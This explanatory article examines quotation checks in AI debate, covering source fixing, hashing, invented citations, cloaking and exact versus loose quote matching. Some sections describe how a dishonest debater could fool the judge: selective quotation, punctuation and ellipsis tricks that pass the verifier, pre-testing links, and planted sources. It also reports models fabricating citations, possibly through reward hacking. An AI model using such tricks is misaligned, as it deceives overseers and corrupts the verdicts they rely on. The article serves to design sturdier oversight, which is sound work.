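# Checking quotations in AI debate: what a judge can trust, and what is lost when the check fails

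## What a quotation check does in a debate

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their overseers. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge with less knowledge or ability, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*. In their version, the debaters state their answers and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method's success depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in such a game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

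The judge does not need to follow the whole argument. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous number, too many for anyone to count, and Bob thinks she is lying. Alice must also split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob chooses again, and they continue until a single number remains, which takes about thirty halvings for a range of a billion numbers. The judge tests whether that number is prime, and the answer decides the debate. This last question, which the judge settles directly without further argument, is called the leaf check, because all the possible arguments can be drawn as a branching tree in which a debate follows one path down to a leaf.

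The judge can test a number herself, but many disputes depend on a document that she has not read and may have no time to read. She then needs a trustworthy way to find out whether the cited source says what the debater claims. The quotation check is the whole procedure for finding this out. Theorists call a source of answers an oracle if a protocol consults it and assumes it is right. A real quotation check is used as an oracle, but it can be wrong, either by accepting a quotation or citation that it should reject (a false pass) or by rejecting one that is sound (a false fail).

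### Pixels as trusted evidence

Irving and colleagues saw early on that debate would need evidence of this kind. When a question comes with material too large for the judge to take in, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky, they propose letting the debaters reveal small parts of it. But they say that "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". If nobody uncovers a tossed coin, for example, two debaters can argue forever about whether it landed heads.

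Irving and colleagues ran a debate experiment in which every pixel shown to the judge really came from the image being debated. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Both debaters could see the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, could not. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had four pixels, or six in a second version. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits seemed more likely. It had been trained in advance on randomly chosen pixels and did not change during the games. The debaters were search programs that ran 10,000 trial continuations before each move and used the judge to score them.

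A debater chose only the position of a pixel, and the judge received the true value from the image, so the debater could not misstate it. A dishonest debater could still choose pixels whose true values misled the judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
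| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a demanding measure because Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted the liar's most successful one. The evidence was equally trustworthy in the last two columns, but with four pixels, most of the gain over random pixels disappeared when the liar could switch from one false digit to another. Reliable evidence helped most against an opponent who had to commit to a single claim.

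Even then, the six-pixel judge chose the wrong digit on about one image in nine, although every pixel it saw was true. The successful lies clustered on particular digits, with a 5 passing as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink. An honest debater could not show a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, which might have disproved the 8.

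Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game with human players, in which the hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say whatever they liked, but each could reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. If Alice described a pixel's color falsely, Bob could reveal that pixel and win. If he didn't, he was in effect admitting that she had told the truth. One reliable check could therefore discourage lying in many statements that nobody checked, provided that it gave the right answer when someone used it. The researchers suggested playing the same game with a hidden Wikipedia page, revealing one word instead of one pixel.

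### From pixels to quotations

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, did something close to this with whole sentences. They gave each possible answer in a reading test its own program, which picked the sentence from the passage most likely to convince a judge who had not seen the rest. All the sentences were genuine, but they could still make a wrong answer more convincing. On a set of English exams, people chose a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time when shown no sentence, and 31.1% of the time after reading the sentence that one of the best programs had picked for it. For right answers, the figure rose from 52.5% to 74.6%.

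*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019. In some trials, the debaters had a full text and the judge saw only limited quotes. The team settled on physics puzzles instead, partly because these force the judge to deal with unfamiliar concepts. Its rules still included another kind of trusted quotation. Debaters had only 250 characters for an entire argument, so they could attach a label such as (3) to a piece of text and use the label from then on. The judge could trust that the label stood for exactly those words.

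That guarantee covers only the words. In a worked example from the same write-up, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to whether there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If the range excludes 5, the claim is false, since only 7 qualifies. If it includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater's sum counts 5 twice. Even when the phrase is quoted exactly, the debater can switch between these two readings. Barnes and colleagues responded by adding cross-examination, in which the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent what the phrase means and can then quote the reply to the judge. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since the phrase was used. They expected the problem to recur, because separating a small piece from an argument tends to remove the context that made it clear.

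The research organization Ought (2020) found a different limit in its work with Roger Ebert's film reviews. One expert built a small tree of claims about a review, supported by quotations from it, and a second expert added rebuttals that could consist only of quotations. People who had not read the review then judged single steps of the tree. At the threshold Ought used to study errors, the procedure accepted nine false claims out of 49 claims in all. In eight of the nine, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. The second expert could do little to point this out, because a quotation can seldom show that something is absent from the review.

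### The hidden-passage experiment

Most later work on debates over documents uses *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. The texts are mostly science-fiction stories and average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The question writers read each text in full. Other readers then answered without a time limit, to confirm that each question had one clear answer. A third group had only 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a keyword. The questions that most of this group got wrong form a hard subset, about half the total. New readers with the text and no time limit got 89.1% of the hard questions right.

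*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) first used these texts for something like a debate. Judges had 90 seconds with the passage, an argument for each of two answers, and short supporting snippets. Clicking a snippet took the judge to its place in the passage. The snippets improved the judges' accuracy. The arguments did not, though the two writers had worked separately and neither had responded to the other.

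In the hidden-passage experiment itself, the judge sees only the debaters' arguments and their quotes from the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had people debate two answers to a hard question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be certified quotes. The judge saw these highlighted in yellow and knew that they were word for word. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues also left out questions that a sentence or two of context would settle, so the judge usually had to combine several quotes to reach an answer. Unlike in the primes example, the debate did not formally narrow to one leaf, and each quote was one small part of a longer argument, with only its wording certified.

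These experiments compare debate with consultancy to find out what the second debater contributes. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half of the time. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human approval, where a model may learn to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is right. They doubled the consultant's limits on text and quotation so that each round could include as much evidence as a round of debate. Judges were still correct more often with debate (84%) than with consultancy (74%), even though consultants revealed more of the story.

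Software can certify quotes for the judge. In the setup described in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the debating model puts its quotes between tags, a program searches the passage for them, and the judge sees each one marked as verified or unverified and is told to trust only the verified ones. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) adopted a similar tool in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A verified quote is therefore a passage that a trusted tool has found word for word in the source and marked as verified for the judge. Anthropic's search was so strict that it marked a quote as unverified even when the model had made a harmless copying error, which is the simplest kind of false fail.

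If the quotation check in a two-sided debate wrongly rejects the one passage on which the honest debater's case depends, the dishonest debater may win, and the judge then endorses the wrong answer, just as if the check had passed a forgery. Wrong rejections do less harm when the judge is ruling on a single answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that when a judge's verdicts serve as a training signal, endorsing a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

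Elasky and colleagues also note that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain in these experiments comes from finding evidence rather than from checking it better. Hiding the passage therefore limits the experiments as a test of debate in general, and some newer work doesn't do it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) pairs a strong model as debater with less capable judges and hides no text from them. When the judge cannot read the source, though, greater ability is a poor substitute for access to it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), model judges searched answers for errors with and without the source text. In answers that contained no errors, they flagged 73–80% of the text without the source and 25–57% with it. A frontier model without the source did worse than a mid-tier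 model that had it, although the comparison covers only a narrow range of judges.

### Four assumptions

When a judge accepts that "the source says what the debater claims" and decides accordingly, she relies on four things at once:

1. The source exists, and everyone in the debate means the same text by it.
2. The quoted words, or the paraphrase, match that text.
3. The omitted context would not change the meaning.
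4. The judge uses the result of the check correctly.

In an invented example, two models debate whether a road bridge can carry heavy trucks. Debater A says it can and quotes the engineers' inspection report: "We found no cracks in the main girders."

Suppose the engineers circulated a draft of their report in March and a final version in June, and the quoted sentence appears only in the draft. A tool that searches the draft will pass the quotation, while Debater B, who has the final version, will call it a fabrication. Each result is correct for the version checked. Even an exact match doesn't help the judge if it is to the wrong version, and no match is possible if the report never existed.

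Now suppose both debaters have the final version of the report, which includes the sentence. An exact search shows whether the quoted words are there. But A might instead have written that the engineers "found the girders sound", a phrase that isn't in the report. Someone then has to decide whether the report supports that claim. This is called a support check, and a model usually does it. In this case the model should not readily accept the claim, because a girder without cracks can still be badly rusted.

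A could quote the report's exact words but leave out the next sentence, "We could reach two of the six." The quotation would be genuine, but the judge would now believe something about six girders that the engineers established for only two. This is selective quotation, which means quoting accurately while leaving out text that would change what the reader concludes. B can repair the damage by quoting the missing sentence, if B notices the omission and has enough characters left.

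If B does so, both sentences reach the judge as verified. She may still count A's mark as evidence for A's answer, though it shows only that the quoted words appear in the source. Or the tool may reject B's quotation over a misplaced comma, and she may conclude that B lied. How she uses the result doesn't change what the tool reports, but it belongs on the list because the debate produces her verdict, and misreading a correct result harms that verdict as much as a wrong result does.

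All four assumptions can hold even if the bridge is cracked. The engineers may have missed a crack in a girder they did reach, and A's quotation of their mistaken finding would still be accurate, fairly presented and correctly understood. This problem rarely arises in the hidden-passage experiments. Michael and colleagues chose fiction so that judges could not answer from prior knowledge, and the text of a story cannot be wrong about what happens in it. An inspection report can be wrong about a bridge, and checking a quotation from the report does not show whether it is. B can still dispute the report, but only by making a new claim, such as that the engineers' instruments were out of calibration that week, and the evidence for that will probably be another document.

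## Establishing that the cited source exists and can be read

The two debaters in the bridge example could each be right about "the engineers' inspection report", because the name fits both the March draft and the June final version. To prevent this, they have to settle on one version before anyone quotes it. The debater who wants to cite the report identifies the version by its title, authors and date, and by a permanent identifier if it has one. A party that neither debater controls then fetches that version and stores a copy. Both debaters may quote only from the stored copy, so a search for A's sentence gives the same result whoever runs it.

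The neutral party will usually be software that belongs to whoever is holding the debate. Its neutrality matters most when it fetches the source. If A supplied the file instead, A could delete a sentence first, and every later check would compare quotations with the altered text.

### Showing that the copy has not changed

A cryptographic hash lets anyone confirm later that the stored copy has not changed. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same string, but moving a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash as the first.

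The neutral party computes the hash when it stores the report and gives the hash to both debaters and the judge. Anyone who later doubts the copy can confirm that the text is the same by computing the hash again and checking that it matches. A mismatch shows that something has changed, but not what or how much.

Researchers also publish hashes to show that they did not adjust a test after seeing the results. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) published the hash of a set of 900 questions before putting any of them to a model. He later found that 45 legal questions concerned cases too recent for the models to know. He replaced them but kept the original file with its own hash, so readers could compare the two versions.

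Web pages need more care because a new advertisement or timestamp changes the hash of the whole file. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), which studies how AI search engines choose their citations, avoids this by hashing only the human-readable content with SHA-256. But extracting that content can lose a table or footnote, so the neutral party should also keep the original file.

A hash cannot show that the copy was genuine when someone stored it. It is also useless if the keeper of the copy holds the only record of the hash, since the keeper can then change both. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors found that the operator of archive.today, a website that stores copies of other pages, had altered some of its copies. Mitchsavl (2026) reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* that the operator had replaced one of their own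 aliases with a blogger's name. The site had already been using its visitors' computers to attack that blogger's website. English Wikipedia had cited archive.today almost 700,000 times, and some sources survived nowhere else. Within two days of the discovery, editors agreed to remove the links. If someone else had recorded hashes when the site made the copies, comparing them with hashes of the current copies would have exposed the changes.

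### A closed set or the open web

The hidden-passage experiments hardly need any of this, because their only source is a story the experimenters chose and gave to both debaters. A debate about a bridge could use a larger closed set of documents, such as all the inspection reports, repair records and design drawings that both sides agree to use. The neutral party can obtain and hash these before the debate starts.

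If the tool accepts only documents on the list, a debater cannot cite one that doesn't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) likewise point out in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that systems that retrieve from a known collection cannot invent a web address. The protection comes from rejecting any document not on the list, and giving a model a good database to search is not enough. Naboulsi cites an earlier finding that commercial legal research tools, which search case law before answering, still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time.

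A closed set of documents can leave out evidence that nobody thought to include. Suppose Debater B wants to argue that the engineers' instruments were out of calibration. If the calibration log isn't in the set, B cannot make the point, even if it is true. Whoever chooses the documents can also tilt the debate. A reasonable compromise is to let either side add documents up to a deadline, provided that the neutral party fetches them and the opponent has time to read them. Each addition then carries the risks of the open web, including the chance that the document does not exist.

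### How often models invent sources

Rao and colleagues measured how often deployed systems cite web addresses that probably never existed. They used answers that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had given to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Eight were ordinary models with web search: Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and smaller variants of the two GPT models. The other two were "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The answers contained about 23,000 links in total.

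The researchers requested every link. When one returned an error or no connection, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. They counted a failed link as stale if the archive had ever saved it, and as invented if it had not. They did not count pages that refused access as failures, since these usually exist and are only blocking automated visitors. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links failed, and between 3% and 13% counted as invented. Six of the ten systems show the range:

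| System | Links that failed | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The last two columns show different faults. The failed links from OpenAI's agent mostly led to real pages that had since gone offline, as one would expect if it used a slightly old index. None of GPT-4.1's failed links had ever been in the archive, which suggests that it made up addresses without retrieving the pages. Google's agent gave the most links, 113 per question, and had the highest rate of invented ones.

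Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but the rates can also be too high, because they counted a real page as invented if it disappeared before the archive saved it. This error is likely to grow. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) describes publishers blocking the archive to keep their articles from AI companies, and when a site forbids snapshots, a missing snapshot is weak evidence that a page never existed. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse.

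Invented references have spread into published research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented citations in 2025. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to Rao and colleagues' summary of that study.

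Peer reviewers had passed all of those papers. Reviewers gain little by looking up each reference, whereas a debater gains a great deal by exposing an opponent's invented source. Courts sometimes reward lawyers for doing the same. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed case-terminating sanctions on an attorney over false AI-generated citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

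### Asking for sources can increase invention

A debater is instructed to support its case, and Naboulsi's study suggests that such instructions make invented citations more likely. He tested twelve open-weight checkpoints, which are saved versions of models that anyone can download, from three model families with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family included a base model, trained only to predict text, and three versions from successive stages of post-training, which trains a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

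The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of them called for well-known works, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation at all. Every model answered every question under four prompts:

- a plain question
- a request for at least two citations
- permission to admit uncertainty
- a request for a long answer that did not mention sources

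Naboulsi registered his hypotheses and analyses before collecting any of the 43,200 answers.

Asking for citations raised the estimated share of post-trained models' answers with at least one invented citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because they seldom cited anything. The study's main result is the 47.8-percentage-point difference between these two changes. Length does not explain this difference, because post-trained models' share was 28 points higher when they were asked for citations than when they were asked for a long answer. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the difference was still 41.5 points, but one of the four base models invented citations more often when asked for them, so the fall does not hold for all base models.

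Naboulsi had suspected reward hacking, in which training teaches a model to score well on a stand-in for the real goal, here by looking well sourced. He had predicted that post-training would increase invention most on the obscure works, but it did not, and he concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. The models may instead have followed an instruction that they could not carry out honestly. Under either explanation, requiring debaters to cite a source for every claim encourages invention, and letting them say "I have no source for this" may reduce it. When the prompt allowed uncertainty, the share of answers that cited anything fell from 68% to 32%.

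Naboulsi also trained a simple program to score answers without checking their sources, using only surface features of the citations, such as how many there were and whether the venues sounded plausible. It scored the post-trained model's answer above the base model's 86% of the time. When he compared only answers with equal numbers of citations, that fell to 52%, close to chance. A judge who is impressed by the number of sources would also reward a model for citing more of them.

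### A checker with uneven access

Naboulsi's method of checking resembles what the neutral party in a debate would have to do. Software first looked up each citation in five indexes, including CourtListener, a database of US court opinions. A model with web search but no access to CourtListener then examined 31,980 citations that the indexes had not confirmed.

The model judged 57% of the legal citations real, compared with 34% of the academic ones and 27% of the medical ones. It settled 48.5% of the legal citations after a single lookup, and judged 90% of those real. Naboulsi worries that one search will often confirm that a case of that name exists without confirming the cited volume and page. If so, the model accepted some invented legal citations as real, and he could not determine how many.

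The model rechecked 6,852 citations that the indexes had accepted and could not reach a verdict on 3.6% of the medical ones and 2.2% of the academic ones. In about a quarter of the unresolved cases across all fields, its notes recorded that a site had refused access. The model was therefore prone to false passes in one field and to missing verdicts in medicine, because of which sources it could open.

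The checker also called some real sources invented. Naboulsi labeled a sample of citations himself without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 48 of the 60 that the checker had called invented. The indexes erred in the other direction, since only 12 of 20 sampled citations they had confirmed were sound. One person's labels on small samples can't establish these rates precisely, but if one in five accusations of forgery in a debate were wrong, it would seriously harm honest debaters.

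### Real titles with wrong details

Many bad references are only partly invented. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with wrong details, such as the wrong authors or year. It cites an analysis of 100 faulty references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were wholly invented, and another 27 gave some wrong details for a real work.

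Naboulsi had to distinguish ordinary mistakes from fabrications. He counted a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title paired with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists.

A debate needs a slightly different test: whether both sides can still use the reference to find the same text. If the engineers wrote only one report and A gives the wrong year, the neutral party can correct the year and continue, and B should gain nothing from the mistake. But if there is a March draft and a June final version, only the date tells them apart, so the neutral party should ask A which version it means before fetching either.

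### Pages that have moved, changed or closed

A real source can also be unavailable even when the web server reports success. Servers answer each request with a status code, such as 200 for success, 403 for access forbidden or 404 for page not found. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) describes re-fetching the sources cited for 6,156 claims. Judged by status code alone, 11.8% of the addresses were dead. Other servers reported success but returned an error message, a substitute page or a placeholder for an abandoned site. Including these, 16.0% of the addresses no longer served the cited content.

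A tool that relies only on the status code could store an error message as the fixed copy, hash it, and then report that A's genuine quotation does not appear in the source. Before storing anything, the neutral party should at least confirm that the fetched text has the right title and contains a full document.

The same confusion inflates estimates of how often pages change after someone cites them. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) summarizes a 2016 study of scholarly references to web pages, in which more than 75% pointed to content that had changed since the citation, though many alterations are trivial. In the more recent data from *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, 274 cited pages seemed to have stopped supporting their claims. But 217 of these were unusable responses, such as error pages, block pages and partly loaded pages, which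 leaves 57 apparent changes of content. A fixed copy protects the debate against edits made after the page is fetched. If the page was edited before then, the debaters need an archived snapshot from when the cited wording was online.

Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors are a larger obstacle than dead links. Rao and colleagues built a link checker that labeled about a fifth of one large collection of links "unknown" because the server had neither delivered the page nor reported it missing. When they opened 600 of these in a real browser, about 32% loaded normally, 57% led to a paywall or block page on a working site, and 11% were dead. So when an automated fetch is inconclusive, the source usually exists.

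Some sites send different text to different readers. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested 4,705 popular websites in October 2026. They requested the same pages as an ordinary browser and as a program that differed only in the name it declared. Under the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's page fetcher uses, the program received the same page as the browser on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Little of the alteration was aimed specifically at AI, since an unknown bot also received altered pages on 2.9% of sites. Chen and colleagues found only four sites where text addressed to AI systems appeared in the AI version but not in the browser version. One of these, a major news publisher's site, included a bank's sponsored copy only in the page it sent to AI agents.

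These rates are for popular sites, but a debater chooses what to cite. Even if such pages are rare, a dishonest debater could seek out one that shows AI agents text that suits its case. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI search engines fetch a page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This would also work for a debate. It also helps if the neutral party can prove who it is. Anthropic's own fetcher, working from an address that the company publishes, obtained 77% of the sampled pages that had refused a program that only claimed to be that fetcher.

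### Documents written to be cited

A planted document passes every test so far, because it exists, anyone can fetch it, and its hash stays the same. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes an experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team. In early 2024 they invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by computer screens, and published two blog posts and two preprints about it. By April, chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were treating the condition as real.

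Scientists also cited the preprints. A journal retracted one dermatology paper on March 30, 2026, because it had three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the authors disagreed with the decision.

An attentive B could easily have discredited these documents. They included thanks to colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated outright that the whole paper was made up, so B could have won the point by quoting that sentence. A serious forger would not include such a sentence. The best protection is for the neutral party to accept only documents that an independent archive saved before anyone announced the question. A debater then cannot write its own evidence after learning which side it has to argue. The archive's date is needed because a forger can choose the date printed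 on the document. This rule does not stop someone who planted a document years earlier with the general topic in mind, and in that case the judge depends on B to show that the source is not credible.

### When nobody can read the source

Sometimes the neutral party tries everything and still cannot obtain the document. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) distinguishes losing access to a genuine source from citing one that never existed, but the judge may not know which has happened. The failure is a sign of dishonesty only under some conditions.

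Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of an honest debater's citations and 60% of a dishonest debater's citations cannot be retrieved. The judge starts out thinking that A is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and then one of A's citations fails. The probability that A is dishonest is now

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%.

The result depends entirely on the gap between the two failure rates, and neither rate is stable:

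| Situation | Honest citations that fail | Dishonest citations that fail | Probability of dishonesty after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 10% | 60% | 86% |
| Honest evidence is often behind paywalls | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Dishonest debaters fail no more often than honest ones | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Dishonest debaters test every link first | 10% | 2% | 17% |

In the last row a failed citation is evidence of honesty, because only an honest debater still cites sources that are hard to obtain. Dishonest debaters could soon stop citing links that fail. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own citations, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models were not trying to deceive anyone, but a dishonest debater could use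 the same tool. It is also easy to find a live link for almost any claim if the page doesn't have to support it, and support is tested in the next check. In a preliminary test a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, so failed links may remain a sign of dishonesty for longer with weak debaters.

Honest debaters cannot adapt so freely, because they have to cite the sources that contain the evidence, whether or not the judge can open them. How often those sources are unreadable depends on the subject. In Rao and colleagues' data, servers refused access to 3–9% of the links in law, 10–22% in chemistry and 21–25% in architecture. Repeated failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If one publisher's paywall blocks five of A's citations, the judge learns no more about A than from a single failure. A fixed penalty for unreadable sources would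 therefore catch careless liars at first, but later fall mainly on honest debaters in fields with many paywalls.

A better rule allows the quotation check three results at this stage: the source is available, the source does not exist, or the matter is unresolved. Only a finding that the source does not exist should count against a debater's honesty, and that finding needs positive evidence, such as the source's absence from a register that should be complete. Naboulsi followed a rule of this kind for legal citations. Academic indexes do not cover US case law, so he did not treat a case's absence from them as evidence, and he recorded a case that CourtListener could not match as unverifiable instead of fabricated.

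If a citation is unresolved, the neutral party should first try harder to get the source, by buying access, asking a library, or accepting the debater's own copy and having the publisher confirm it. If that fails, the judge can borrow another of Naboulsi's precautions. He repeated his analysis counting every unverifiable citation as fabricated, and his main conclusions held. The judge can likewise decide the debate twice, once as if the unread source contains what A claims and once as if A had never cited it, and if the answer is the same both times, the source doesn't affect the decision.

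If the answer differs, declaring the debate undecided would let any losing debater force a draw by citing something unobtainable. Ignoring the citation prevents this and is probably the better default when debates are frequent and access is good, but an honest debater whose only evidence is behind a paywall may lose. Where a wrong verdict would do serious harm, as it would for the bridge, leaving the question open until someone obtains the document is safer than ruling without it.

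Some evidence was never written down. An engineer may have seen a crack and mentioned it to a colleague, but left it out of both versions of the report. The neutral party could ask her for a statement, then date and hash it. Both sides could then quote it like any other source, although it would establish only that she reported the crack. If she is unavailable, B can still argue that the crack exists. The judge should treat this as an unsourced claim, which weakens B's case but isn't evidence that B forged anything.

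## Checking that the source says it: exact words and paraphrase

Once both debaters share a fixed copy of the engineers' report, a program can search it for the sentence Debater A attributes to it. This check matters because judges rely heavily on quotes, as 81% of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey said they mostly did. But the search only matches exact words, so a paraphrase needs a support check, which is much harder to automate.

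### Searching for the quoted words

Khan and colleagues' tool removes punctuation and capitalization from both the quotation and the story, then looks for an exact match. It checks only text inside quotation tags, so a debater can avoid the check by inventing a sentence and putting it in ordinary quotation marks. The judge's only protection against this is the instruction to trust only verified quotes.

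Deleting punctuation before comparing a quotation with the source allows a quotation with a missing comma to pass, but sometimes the meaning depends on the comma. Suppose a character in the story asks whether the king executed the traitors and hears the reply, "No, traitors were spared." A dishonest debater quotes this as "No traitors were spared", which means the king killed them all. Without punctuation the two sentences are identical, so the tool verifies the false one. The judge then reads the debater's version, because the tool marks the debater's words as verified and does not replace them with the source's.

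A stricter search, such as the pattern match in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, catches more of these distortions but also rejects more quotations with honest mistakes. The invented examples below compare a search for the exact characters with one that ignores punctuation and capitalization.

| In the stored copy | What the debater quotes | Exact characters | Punctuation and capitals ignored |
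|---|---|---|---|
| No, traitors were spared | No traitors were spared | Rejects, correctly | Accepts, wrongly |
| a crack of 1.5 mm | a crack of 15 mm | Rejects, correctly | Accepts, wrongly |
| unable to carry heavy trucks | able to carry heavy trucks | Accepts, wrongly | Accepts, wrongly |
| In June, we closed one lane | In June we closed one lane | Rejects, wrongly | Accepts, correctly |
| the grey paint had blistered | the gray paint had blistered | Rejects, wrongly | Rejects, wrongly |
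| We found no craeks (a scanning error) | We found no cracks | Rejects, wrongly | Rejects, wrongly |
| We found no cracks, even after cleaning, in the main girders | We found no cracks ... in the main girders | Rejects, wrongly | Rejects, wrongly |

"Able to carry heavy trucks" passes both searches because "able" is the end of "unable". The tool can avoid this error by accepting only matches that start and end with whole words. The quotation with the ellipsis fails because, once the dots are gone, the tool searches for "cracks" directly followed by "in", but the report has other words between them.

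Wrong rejections did little harm in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Their human judges gave 161 wrong verdicts out of 953. The researchers found that an honest expert's use of unverified quotes had contributed to 3% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy and to none in debate. The stories were clean digital texts, which made copying easy. The debaters also drafted 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one after the tool had marked the quotes. An honest debater who miscopied a sentence in one draft could therefore still get it right in another. However, a dishonest debater also gets 16 chances to produce a distortion that the tool misses.

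### What looser matching gains and costs

How much a looser search helps depends on why quotations fail. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that lists parents' concerns about their children, each with a quote meant to be in the parent's own words. The test ignored spaces and differences in how computers encode the same character. GPT-5.4 quoted verbatim 46.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 40.6%. Ignoring punctuation as well raised both figures to 59.4%, so about four in ten quotes still failed. The test set had only ten interviews, and the instructions did not say that quotes must be exact copies.

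Models do much better when told to copy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and told them to attach a verbatim quote to every claim. Their search accepted exact matches, matches that differed only in capitals, symbols or formatting, and quotes with an ellipsis in the middle. Eleven models attached at least one acceptable quote to at least 90% of their claims. Every quote from Claude Opus 5 passed, but only 69.0% of those from the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did, even though the tolerance for formatting helped Haiku most.

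Each kind of tolerance lets some distortions through. If the tool accepts an ellipsis whenever both halves of the quotation appear in the source, a debater can quote "The girders are not safe for heavy trucks" as "The girders are ... safe for heavy trucks". A tool can also accept quotations that differ from the source by a few characters, to allow for scanning errors and variant spellings. But "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by only one character, as do "15 tons" and "75 tons".

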